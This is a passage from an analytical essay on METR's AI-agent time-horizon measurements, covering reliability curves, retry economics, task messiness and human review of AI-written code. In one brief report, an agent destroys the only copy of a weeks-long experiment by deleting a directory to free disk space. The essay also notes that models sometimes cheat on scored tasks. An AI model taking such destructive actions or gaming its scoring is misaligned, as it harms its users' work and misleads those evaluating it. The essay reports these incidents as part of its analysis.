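| With a reliability ceiling | 7 hours 4 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes | 5.0 |
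| With one slope for all agents | 7 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 5.2 |
| Weibull curve | 6 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 14 minutes | 5.5 |

(The Weibull curve comes from the statistics of equipment failure and lifetimes.) All four ratios fall within the original study's range of 4 to 6. The gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons has therefore probably stayed near fivefold, and much of its apparent widening comes from how METR fits the curve.

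Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve improved predictions around both the 50 and 80 percent levels, which supports using the data at 80 percent at all. For the strongest agents, their curve is nearly the same as the version of METR's curve with a shared slope.

### Horizons at 99 percent

Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, according to METR's January note. METR's entire suite that month had 228. An agent that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so a perfect score on 300 tasks is reasonable evidence of a failure rate below 1%.

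Measuring a 99 percent horizon would also require tasks that are almost free of errors. If 2 percent of them had broken instructions or faulty scoring, no agent could exceed 98 percent, and METR would estimate every agent's 99 percent horizon as zero. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend like those at 50 and 80 percent, because those two trends are so similar. This is plausible, but the estimated length of a 99 percent horizon depends almost entirely on which curve one assumes.

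The simplest alternative to METR's curve comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work in a task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

p = (1/2)^(t / h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two.

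The constant failure rate also fixes the ratios between horizons. The 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon (log 0.5 / log 0.8) and about 70 times the 99% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original study measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Judged by eye, Ord's curve fitted the results of six agents about as well as METR's did, with one parameter instead of two.

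Ord suggested that this pattern arises because a task consists of many steps, each of which the agent has to get right, and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The people METR timed did not follow the same pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would put them at about 6 percent on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. But the human data also mixes people of different ability, which alone would make the success rate fall more slowly on long tasks, because the people who still succeed there are mostly the stronger ones.

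In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, which adds a parameter k for how the failure rate changes:

p = (1/2)^((t / h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every agent, mostly near 0.6. At that value, an agent that has completed ten hours' worth of a task fails at about 40 percent of the rate it did after one hour. As models improved, their failure rate fell throughout the task but k hardly changed, which again implies a roughly constant ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon, about 6.6 for a k of 0.6.

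For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the three curves give:

| Success rate | METR's curve (β = 0.86) | Constant failure rate | Weibull (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 hours | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 95% | 1.3 hours | 3 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

The horizons given by the curves differ by a factor of two at 80 percent reliability and by a factor of 17 at 99 percent. In fits to real data, Ord estimates that the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon is a twentieth of the one from METR's type of curve. METR's type fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. The two did about equally well in METR's test on tasks left out of the fitting.

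The falling failure rate doesn't establish that agents recover from their mistakes. METR's data records whether a run passed, and Hamilton used the length of the whole task as the time the agent survived, so nobody observed failures becoming rarer within a run. Ord had pointed out in the 2025 paper that if some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the average failure rate falls with length even when the rate within each task is constant.

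### What a 50 percent success rate can mean

Differences between tasks matter for anyone who wants to use the agent. A 50 percent success rate could mean that the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, or that it solves each task on half its tries.

METR's results fall in between. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin flip, six runs on the same task would have all succeeded or all failed only 3 percent of the time.

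Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across all 26 models. Every run of a model on a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60 percent if runs were independent. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks.

An 80 percent horizon is also hard to interpret because an agent may be more reliable on some tasks than on others of the same length. If it always solves four out of five tasks of a certain length and never solves the fifth, its average success rate is 80 percent, but it is certain to solve a typical task. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are off by an order of magnitude, and plots the success curve for a typical task separately from the average over all tasks. The average matters to a manager who assigns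 the agent whatever comes up. A manager who has learned which tasks the agent can do may get a success rate far above 80 percent by assigning only those.

Tasks that one model solves unreliably can become reliable with the next release. Claude Opus 4.5 solved four of the RE-Bench research engineering problems in 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, solved three of them every time and the other in 86 percent of runs. The problems are public, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimising a score, so the same jump may not occur in research that has no score to optimise.

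### When trying again helps

An agent's runs are cheap compared with a researcher's time, so an obvious remedy for unreliability is to run it several times. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run independently has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent with three runs and 99.9 percent with ten. With enough runs, an agent could then reach almost any desired reliability on tasks at its 50 percent horizon.

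GPT-5's results show that repeated runs help less when they are not independent. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third of tasks, three runs raise its overall success rate from 50 percent to 62.5 percent. No number of runs can raise it above 67 percent, because GPT-5 fails another third every time. In Kwa and colleagues' tests on changes to METR's own software, three AI models, the latest of them o1, failed one task in all of about 30 runs. The task was to write simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes.

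Whether retrying is economical also depends on how quickly the success rate falls on tasks beyond the agent's horizon. *Agent economics*, a rough calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes Ord's constant failure rate and concludes that the cost of each success grows exponentially with task length, while the cost of human work grows only in proportion to it. Under that assumption, an agent would need an average of 1,024 attempts per success on tasks ten times as long as its 50 percent horizon. METR's curve with a β of 0.86 gives about eight. A cheaper agent could easily make up for needing eight attempts, but lowering its cost would do little to offset 1,024. The conclusion that long tasks will stay uneconomic therefore depends on the constant failure rate, which Ord has since abandoned.

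Both calculations assume that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. If nobody can, running an agent ten times produces ten results with no way to choose the right one. Taking the most common answer helps only if the runs produce comparable answers and their errors differ.

An imperfect check limits how reliable the accepted results can be, no matter how many times the agent runs. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct result, but also one wrong result in five. If the agent is right half the time, 83 percent of the accepted results are correct. To raise that to 99 percent, the reviewer has to catch 99 of every 100 wrong results. If the agent is right only a tenth of the time, most of the results the original reviewer accepts are wrong.

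Much machine learning engineering can be checked quickly and reliably, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster. Research often has no check that is both quick and reliable. If an agent reports that a new training method gives a small improvement, the improvement could come from chance, a bug or a badly tuned comparison. Running the agent again may repeat the same error. An independent replication is a better check, but it can take as much time and computing power as the original experiment.

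### How reliable an agent has to be

The necessary success rate depends on how long it takes to check an attempt compared with doing the task. Suppose a researcher needs T hours to do a task and C hours to check the agent's attempt, and does the task personally if the attempt fails. The expected time is C + (1 − p) × T. This is less than T whenever

p > C / T

If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, an agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time breaks even, leaving aside what it costs to run. A 50 percent horizon is then a stricter standard than necessary. If checking takes half as long as the work, the agent breaks even at 50 percent, and if it takes 90 percent as long, the agent has to succeed 90 percent of the time to break even.

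Kwa and colleagues measured how long it took to check agents' attempts at those changes to METR's software. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes per attempt on average. At that average, an agent would have to succeed 18 percent of the time to save as much time as the checking takes on a fix that would take a maintainer 20 minutes, and 70 percent of the time on a five-minute fix. Outside contractors took 8 minutes per attempt, and their scores had correlations with one another of 50 to 60 percent, compared with 88 to 91 percent among maintainers, so the best checks took up the time of the people whose work the agent was supposed to replace.

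The break-even formula leaves out the time people spend writing instructions and waiting for the agent, both of which METR lists in its January note. METR also warns there that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that agents take over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to sort out.

Some work is so hard to check that people have to take the result largely on trust. METR thinks some tasks of this kind need a success rate of at least 98 percent to be worth automating. An agent breaks even at that rate if a hidden failure loses 50 times as much as the agent saves on each task. In research, a wrong result could easily lose that much if other experiments build on it for weeks.

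A company can therefore delegate research tasks at the 50% horizon, or even beyond it, if it can easily check the results. For results it has to take on trust, the 95% or 99% horizon is the relevant one. If an agent has a 50% horizon of a working week, the three curves give a 95% or 99% horizon of between two minutes and three hours.

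## Messiness and its measured effect on success rates

METR measures how messy a task is using 16 features, including whether the result is easy to check. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved about as fast on both. If the same holds for research, messiness only means that agents will reach the forecast abilities later. But every task they compared was cleaner than a typical research project.

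### The 16 factors

Each feature, or factor, is a yes-or-no question, and a task's messiness score is the number of yes answers, from 0 to 16. Every factor counts equally, whether it is a nuisance or the main difficulty of the task. Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to be common in real work and to make tasks harder for agents. Two contractors and one researcher then labelled the roughly 100 tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench.

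Some of the definitions are quite strict. A task has irreversible mistakes if a worker at the 20th percentile of the field has more than a 20 percent chance of making an error in the first half of the work that permanently lowers their maximum possible score. A research example is tuning a method on the test data. Researchers can then no longer use that data to check whether the method works on anything new, and they may have no other data to use.

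A resource counts as limited only if it runs out, it is hard to replace, and using it wisely matters more than the usual limits on time and cost. In machine learning this is often computing power. A team with enough for only one large training run has to use small runs to decide what goes into it.

An environment counts as changing if it shifts in ways that matter even when the agent does nothing. A live recommendation system is a changing environment, unlike a fixed training dataset, because its users and content change while an experiment is running.

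Several factors concern how hard it is to measure success. A person might have to judge the result, the instructions might not say how the judge will weigh competing goals, or the worker might have no way to check an answer before submitting it. A task can also have a clear target that doesn't capture what the requester wants. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a request for a good small model, which someone could answer with a model that meets the stated accuracy target but takes a minute to produce each token (a word or part of a word).

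Novelty here means an unusual constraint or property that causes much of a task's difficulty. This is narrower than what researchers usually mean by the word, and none of the 16 factors directly measures whether a task needs a new idea.

### Scoring a research project

Suppose a researcher has an idea for a new learning-rate schedule, a rule for how large a step a model's training takes at each stage. The schedule might let small language models reach the same quality with less computing power. The researcher has six weeks to test it and write a conference paper, and can afford 40 training runs, several of which have to go at once. METR's definitions give roughly these answers:

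| Factor | Present? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | Yes | It is a whole project that nobody has simplified |
| Limited resource | Yes | There is computing power for only 40 runs |
| Hard to reset | Yes | Nobody can get back the computing power they have spent |
| Irreversible mistakes | Yes | A bug could waste half the runs before anyone notices |
| Changing environment | No | The data and code stay the same unless the researcher changes them |
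| Unclear cause and effect | Yes | A better result could come from the schedule, from chance or from another setting |
| Not scored purely by a program | Yes | Reviewers judge the paper |
| Unstated need to generalise | Yes | Reviewers will expect the schedule to work on other models too |
| Scoring not fully described | Yes | Reviewers could value a large gain more than thorough tests, or the reverse |
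| Opponents exploit weaknesses | No | The task has no opponent |
| No means of checking provided | Yes | No program can confirm the conclusion partway through |
| Real-time coordination | Yes | Several training runs have to go at once |
| Self-modification | No | An agent would not have to change its own code or tools |
| Self-improvement | No | An agent would not have to make itself more capable |
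| Information seeking | Yes | Only experiments can show how the schedule behaves |
| Novel situation | Yes | Nobody has found settings for this schedule that the researcher could copy |

The project scores 12, although some of the answers are debatable and three of the "yes" answers come from the same shortage of computing power. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper. The tasks in their suite averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8.

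Turning the same idea into a benchmark task shows why the scores are so low. The agent gets working training code, a target for the model's error, a script that measures the error on demand, and as many short runs as it wants. Nine of the twelve yeses become noes. The task still scores 3 because the agent has to work out what causes a better result, gather information by experiment, and deal with an unfamiliar schedule. Much of the mess is gone because someone has to define success exactly before a program can score the task.

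### The penalty for each factor

Kwa and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of messiness from that of length. For each HCAST task, they compared the agents' success rate with the rate they would expect from the task's length alone. They called the difference excess success, and fitted a straight line to see how it changed with the messiness score:

excess success = constant − 0.081 × messiness score

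Each additional factor therefore lowered the average success rate by about 8 percent, but the paper defines excess success inconsistently. In one place it uses the actual rate minus the expected rate, which would make the penalty 8 percentage points. In another it also divides that difference by the expected rate, which would make the penalty 8 percent of the expected rate.

Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in excess success (R² = 0.251). Different agents also tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38. So something other than length makes some tasks harder for agents in general, and messiness appears to be part of it.

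Converting the penalty into task length makes it easier to compare with a time horizon. If the penalty is 8 percentage points, one more messiness factor lowers a 50 percent success rate to 42 percent. With a slope parameter of 0.86, making the task about 1.5 times as long would have the same effect. If every further factor had the same effect on the odds of success, a project with a messiness score of 9 would be as hard as a task of average messiness in the suite that takes people nine times as long. A project scoring 15 would be as hard as one that takes nearly 90 times as long. If agents' time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would need between one and two years to make up the difference. If the penalty is instead 8 percent of the expected success rate, the two projects would be only as hard as tasks that take about three and nine times as long.

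These figures extend the penalty far beyond the tasks used to estimate it. If the original straight line continued, an agent that solves half of the tasks of average messiness would solve 3 percent of tasks scoring 9 and less than zero percent of tasks scoring 15, which is impossible.

Even within the suite, the size of the penalty is uncertain. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the curve that predicts success from length already captures some of the effect of messiness, which makes the estimated penalty too small. The estimate may also be pushed too high because Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they thought caused trouble for models of the time. They warn that an adjustment for messiness may work less well for models released much earlier or later.

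The expected success rates are imprecise too. Because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, an agent will seem to do worse than expected on a 2-minute task and better than expected on a 30-minute one, even if the two are equally messy. Many of the models in the original study had horizons in that range.

Kwa and colleagues deliberately made one task messier. The original task was to find a fact in a collection of documents, and the question included the name of the relevant report. They removed that name, gave the folders random numbers and gave the files meaningless names such as "final". People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 to 50 percent.

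The original question misled the model by mentioning an "AR report" when the document was called the "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly. About a hundred runs across the two versions are too few to be sure that o1 did better on the messier one. But the test shows that a change that doubles the time people need doesn't necessarily hurt an agent, so a count of messy features can be a poor guide to how well an agent will do on any single task.

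### Messier and cleaner tasks over time

The argument that growth in time horizons extends to research depends on premise 3, that messiness shortens the horizon by a factor that doesn't grow. Kwa and colleagues tested whether agents were improving more slowly on messy work by splitting the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half and tracking the success rates on each.

On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half. Success rates were lower on the messier tasks, but they did not obviously improve more slowly at any task length. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 solved none of the messier tasks, and later models showed no sign of plateauing on them.

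Equal gains in percentage points don't imply equal growth in the horizon, because the success curve is steepest in the middle. Suppose success rates rose from 30 to 70 percent on the cleaner tasks and from 10 to 50 percent on the messier ones. With the same slope parameter as before, the horizon would have grown sevenfold on the cleaner tasks and thirteenfold on the messier ones. If the rates had risen from 50 to 90 percent and from 20 to 60 percent, the horizon would have grown thirteenfold on the cleaner tasks and eightfold on the messier ones. The gap between the two horizons could have narrowed or widened somewhat.

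The results are evidence against a large difference in growth. In the first example, if the horizon on messy tasks had doubled half as often, success on them would have risen from 10 percent to 21 percent rather than 50 percent. Premise 3 is therefore fairly well supported for short, moderately messy tasks up to the spring of 2025.

However, the comparison uses few tasks, with only about 50 in each half. The messier half has especially few short tasks because, as Kwa and colleagues note, very few short tasks had high messiness scores. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had too little data for some analyses of parts of the suite. A few unusual tasks can also affect the results for the whole suite. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR said that the estimated horizons depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length, including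 how messy those tasks are.

The comparison also ends in May 2025, so it doesn't cover the faster growth in the horizon since then. If reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks caused much of that speed-up, the gap between clean and messy work may have started to widen after May 2025.

### Witkin's objection

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR should have put first its graph of agents' success on the messier half of the tasks. None of the models tested at the time had a success rate above 30 percent on that half. If the messier tasks are closer to real software engineering, he argues, the familiar chart of rising horizons greatly overstates what agents can do.

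The 30 percent figure is a good reason for caution about the models of early 2025, but it combines the effects of messiness and length. The success rate on the messier tasks of under an hour had risen by 40 points by May 2025, so it must have been at least 40 percent by then. The longer tasks lower the average for the messier half. To measure the effect of messiness alone, we have to compare tasks of similar length, as the regression tries to do.

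The figure is also out of date. Even within the original study, success on the seven research engineering problems rose from 7 percent for o1 to 40 percent for its successor o3. METR's results page gives horizons for many later models but doesn't score messier tasks separately. The best of these models have almost certainly passed 30 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of the longest software tasks at least some of the time, and longer tasks are generally messier.

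Defenders of the chart reply that the trend in success rates matters more than their level. A low rate in early 2025 doesn't rule out a high one two years later, and success rates improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks.

Witkin answers that the flaws in the data could distort the trend too, because they don't affect every task equally. He estimates that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original suite carried some risk that models had seen the task or its solution in training. METR says about 15 percent of the enlarged suite is public. If newer models have seen more of the public tasks, their horizons will look longer than they should.

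Witkin's other main concern is the people METR timed on the tasks. METR recruited many of them through its employees' contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, and they often worked outside their specialty. Witkin suggests that specialists would be much faster on long tasks but only slightly faster on very short ones, which leave less room for improvement. In that case, the true task lengths are closer together than METR's figures, and the horizon has grown more slowly than METR estimates.

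If METR's times were right for one-minute tasks but five times too long for eight-hour tasks, with the error increasing steadily in between, the doubling time would be 4.9 months instead of 3.6. With an 18-fold error at eight hours, it would be 6.8 months. That would delay a month-long horizon considerably, but growth would still be exponential.

Some of the evidence Witkin quotes suggests the opposite bias. METR found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75 percent of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead adds proportionally more to short tasks than to long ones. Correcting for it would spread the task lengths further apart and make the estimated growth faster, but nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the opposite one.

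A reader on Transformer objected that the chart must contain some information, and asked for concrete predictions about where the trend would fail. Witkin replied that the data were too noisy to change anyone's views, except perhaps those of someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering. That goes too far, because adding random error to the human times had little effect on the results in METR's own tests, and similar trends have appeared on other benchmarks, although those share some of the flaws. The 30 percent figure comes from the same tasks, so if the data are too noisy to learn from, we can't learn anything from that figure either.

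### The missing top of the scale

A more serious problem for the forecast is that the suite contains almost nothing as messy as research. The average messiness score was 3.2, so the messier half of the tasks can't average more than 6.4, even if every task in the cleaner half scored zero. The trend comparison therefore covered only clean and moderately messy tasks. A research project that scores 12 is messier than any task in the suite.

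Tasks with higher messiness scores also have different kinds of mess. Kwa and colleagues report that a program scores every task and that none involves working with other autonomous agents. Few tasks have scarce resources or punish a single mistake, and the environment usually doesn't change. When a factor is the same for almost every task, the data can't show how much it matters. The 8 percent penalty comes from the factors that vary within the suite, and the missing ones could matter much more or less. For example, agents' success rates are substantially lower when a person judges the whole result than when a program judges the tested parts.

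Messy features may also make one another worse. An agent that gets quick feedback can correct a mistake, but without feedback it may build on the mistake until its budget runs out. In two of the hardest tasks for their length in the original suite, the agent had to guess a hidden function, each test of a guess had a substantial downside, and agents often couldn't tell whether their answer was right. These features usually occur together in research.

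There could also be an opposite effect, because some factors overlap. In the learning-rate schedule example, one shortage of computing power accounted for three points. A tenth factor could therefore add less difficulty than the third did. The suite has no tasks with scores of 9 or more, so its results can't show which effect is stronger or whether agents improve on such tasks as quickly as on cleaner ones.

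The way METR builds its tasks makes this gap hard to close. METR says it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If very messy work is further off than that, it will rarely get into the suite. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. A change in the mix of messy and clean tasks could therefore affect the measured trend even if agents improved at the same rate on both.

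The task suite that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 comes closer to testing work without a clear score. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are still much worse at messy work than at coding, but finding out whether they are also improving more slowly at it would take results from several generations of models on the same tasks.

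### Can anyone predict which tasks agents find hard?

In 2026, a researcher used METR's task data to try to predict from tasks' features which ones agents would find harder than their length suggests, and found almost no pattern. If messiness explains why agents fail, such predictions should be possible.

The researcher had GPT-5.4 grade the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on about 25 factors. GPT-5.4 could explore each task's files and use the same tools as an agent attempting it. The factors included whether an agent could check its score with few resources, whether mistakes were easy to undo, whether the work was similar to what models are trained on, and whether known methods were enough. Several factors combined simpler ones. For example, one was true if an agent could measure its progress with few resources and didn't need a new idea.

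The researcher then compared these grades with the results of four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. As before, the measure was each model's actual success rate on a task minus the rate expected from the task's length, averaged over the four models. Before seeing the full results, the researcher named the three factors that seemed most promising and a longer list that seemed worth testing.

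The three main factors had small effects, one of them opposite to the expected direction. On the longer list, only one factor had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction after a correction for testing many factors at once. Agents did somewhat better when known methods were enough to solve the task, but this effect was barely significant, and only on one of three statistical measures. The confidence intervals were wide, so the analysis doesn't rule out sizeable effects.

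GPT-5.4's grades may be part of the problem, because it had no model solutions to help it judge how much new thinking a task needed and had to guess what other models had seen in training. The researcher spot-checked only a few grades and found them reasonable, but didn't always understand the task well enough to be confident. Random errors in the grades would make real effects look smaller. GPT-5.4 may also misjudge the same tasks that similar models fail. If a task looks routine but contains a trap, a grader that misses the trap will rate the task as easy, and the agents' failure will seem unrelated to any factor.

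The other half of the comparison also had errors. METR gives a run zero if the model cheats, even if the model could have solved the task honestly. Some human completion times are wrong, which makes an agent's success look unexpected when it isn't. The tasks are also all automatically scored technical work, so they differ too little in some of the features that might matter most. The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. The researcher thinks the most likely reasons are how closely the work resembles the training material and whether agents can improve a solution in small, measurable steps.

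The result is hard to reconcile with the original finding that messiness explained a quarter of the unexpected successes and failures. Newer agents may cope better with moderate mess, in which case the penalty within the suite has shrunk, which would fit the assumption that it is fixed or falling. Or the 2025 factors may have matched the weaknesses of models at the time, as Kwa and colleagues warned. But the two analyses used different factors, graders and models, so we can't tell which change made the difference. A better test would repeat the 2025 regression with the original human labels and the newer models' results on the same tasks.

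## Unclear goals, sparse feedback and recovery from errors

Researchers can see how messy work makes an agent fail by reading its code and the log of its run, but not by counting a task's messy features. Agents have been getting better at handling the unclear goals, sparse feedback and errors typical of research, at least on tasks that a program can score. There is much less evidence about other tasks.

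### Unclear goals and missing context

A goal is unclear when the instructions leave out part of what would count as success, even if that part is obvious to people who know the project. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean knowledge that experienced employees have about a job but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. The maintainer of a program may remember similar bugs, know where in the code to look, and know whether colleagues would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A machine learning researcher may know that one of the lab's datasets has bad labels.

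The changes to METR's own software do need such context. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on five of the software's recent issues, one of them split in two. Maintainers graded each proposed change by hand, giving it 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
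|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a file-not-found error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 8: reweighting runs | 20 minutes | 113 minutes (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, part 1 | 235 minutes | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, part 2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (1) | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11: comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers comes from only four of these tasks. The ratio was between 14 and 19 on the three five-minute tasks and less than six on the 20-minute task, but the extra time was similar, at 64 to 93 minutes. If a newcomer needs an hour or two to get to know a project whatever the task, missing context would barely raise the ratio on a task that takes a week. But longer tasks probably need more context, and the contractor who spent 113 minutes still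 hadn't produced a change that the maintainers could merge.

Issue 1 included the full error message and the name of the missing file, and o1 did well on it. Issue 8 consisted of a title and one sentence stating that the method for estimating uncertainty did not reweight runs, and all 15 attempts by the models scored zero. Issue 8 was a bigger job than issue 1, but the models also failed every run on issue 11, which a maintainer could do as quickly as issue 1.

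Contractors struggled because they often didn't know the tools, and had to remind themselves what bootstrapping was. The models knew the tools but seemed to have trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Even so, the models' success rates were in line with how long the contractors took, so METR's horizons already include some of the penalty for missing context. Kwa and colleagues tested only models from 2024, so their study can't show whether that penalty is shrinking.

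### Code that passes its tests

An automatic test covers only the requirements written into it. A reviewer can also judge whether code is readable, well documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR has run two studies of how much difference this makes.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38 percent of runs (95 percent interval 19 to 57). METR reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

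All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong even though it passed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing change, about a third of the time the whole job had taken, so the agent had done a good part of the work. But four changes are a very small sample, the people who estimated the repair times weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

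METR (2026) published a larger study in March, in which four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 had written the changes in attempts to fix 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a 34 percent approval rate became 50 percent.

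After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic scoring.

If reviewers rejected half of an agent's passing work, however long the task, the agent would produce acceptable work only a quarter of the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. With a slope parameter of 0.86, METR's curve gives a 25% success rate for tasks 3.6 times as long as that horizon, so the loss equals about seven months of growth at the latest rate. The agent's rate of acceptable work also couldn't exceed 50%, even on the shortest tasks.

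In practice the loss would be smaller, because authors can usually revise their work after a review, and these agents couldn't. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. But the human solutions to these issues changed only about 17 lines on average, and larger changes give a reviewer more to object to.

The gap between automatic test scores and scores under review hasn't clearly narrowed. Scores under review rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap seemed to shrink in one of the three projects, scikit-learn.

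The reasons for rejection did become less serious. Claude Opus 4's work was approved hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so it may depend more on how a company trains its models than on their general ability.

A research group can write down its coding conventions more easily than it can specify which results would be interesting or which other explanations a sceptical colleague would want to rule out. Code review hardly tests for unclear goals like these.

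Other requirements are so obvious that nobody thinks to write them down. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion destroyed weeks of computation, but the run still counted as a success.

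### Sparse feedback

Feedback is sparse when an agent gets few signs of whether its work is going well, or gets them late or at a high cost. A programmer can often run a set of tests in seconds, while a researcher may wait a week for a training run to finish and then get a single number that may differ from the previous result only by chance.

Sparse feedback makes it harder for an agent to correct its work and for a company to train the agent with reinforcement learning. An automatic benchmark has everything such training needs, including a way to score the result, so companies can train their models on very similar tasks. In its January note on the method's limits, METR concluded that a test without this bias would have to be more realistic than the AI companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

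Benchmarks can therefore overstate ability on other work even if no model has seen the test questions. How much this matters for research depends on how well skills carry over. An agent that has learned to debug programs on scored tasks will probably be better at debugging a failed experiment. It will have had less practice at deciding whether a surprising result is real, because automatic scoring usually can't determine which decision is right.

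AI models may be able to do some of that scoring. METR argued in 2025 that if AI judges can give useful rewards for work that is hard to score with a program, the gap between automatic tests and human review is less likely to be a lasting barrier.

Agents did especially badly, relative to task length, on the two hidden-function tasks in METR's original suite, where they had reason to limit how many guesses they tested. Experimental research is similar, because a team can run only a few experiments and has to choose the most informative ones.

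The agents tended to assume they already knew how to do a task, and looked for information only after something went wrong. In one task, a local file contained a guide to a programming interface, but they typically guessed the commands first and opened the guide after getting an error. In another, they couldn't read a file because they didn't know its encoding, so they tried one encoding after another. Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified it. Guessing wastes little time if an error message comes back at once, but it's a bad habit if every guess takes a training run.

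Agents can improve very fast when they have a score to work on, as the jump on RE-Bench between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed. The comparison by METR covers six public tasks that the older model hadn't fully mastered. These are five of them:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Success rate, Opus 4.5 | Success rate, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (RE-Bench) | Train the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions | 0% | 100% |
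| Rust contest (RE-Bench) | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in the language Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling law (RE-Bench) | Predict the best settings for a training run from runs less than a fiftieth of its size | 25% | 86% |
| Embedding repair (RE-Bench) | Restore a language model with scrambled internal word codes | 50% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression | Work out a hidden function | 0% | 83% |

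Both models failed every attempt at the sixth, a research task from HCAST.

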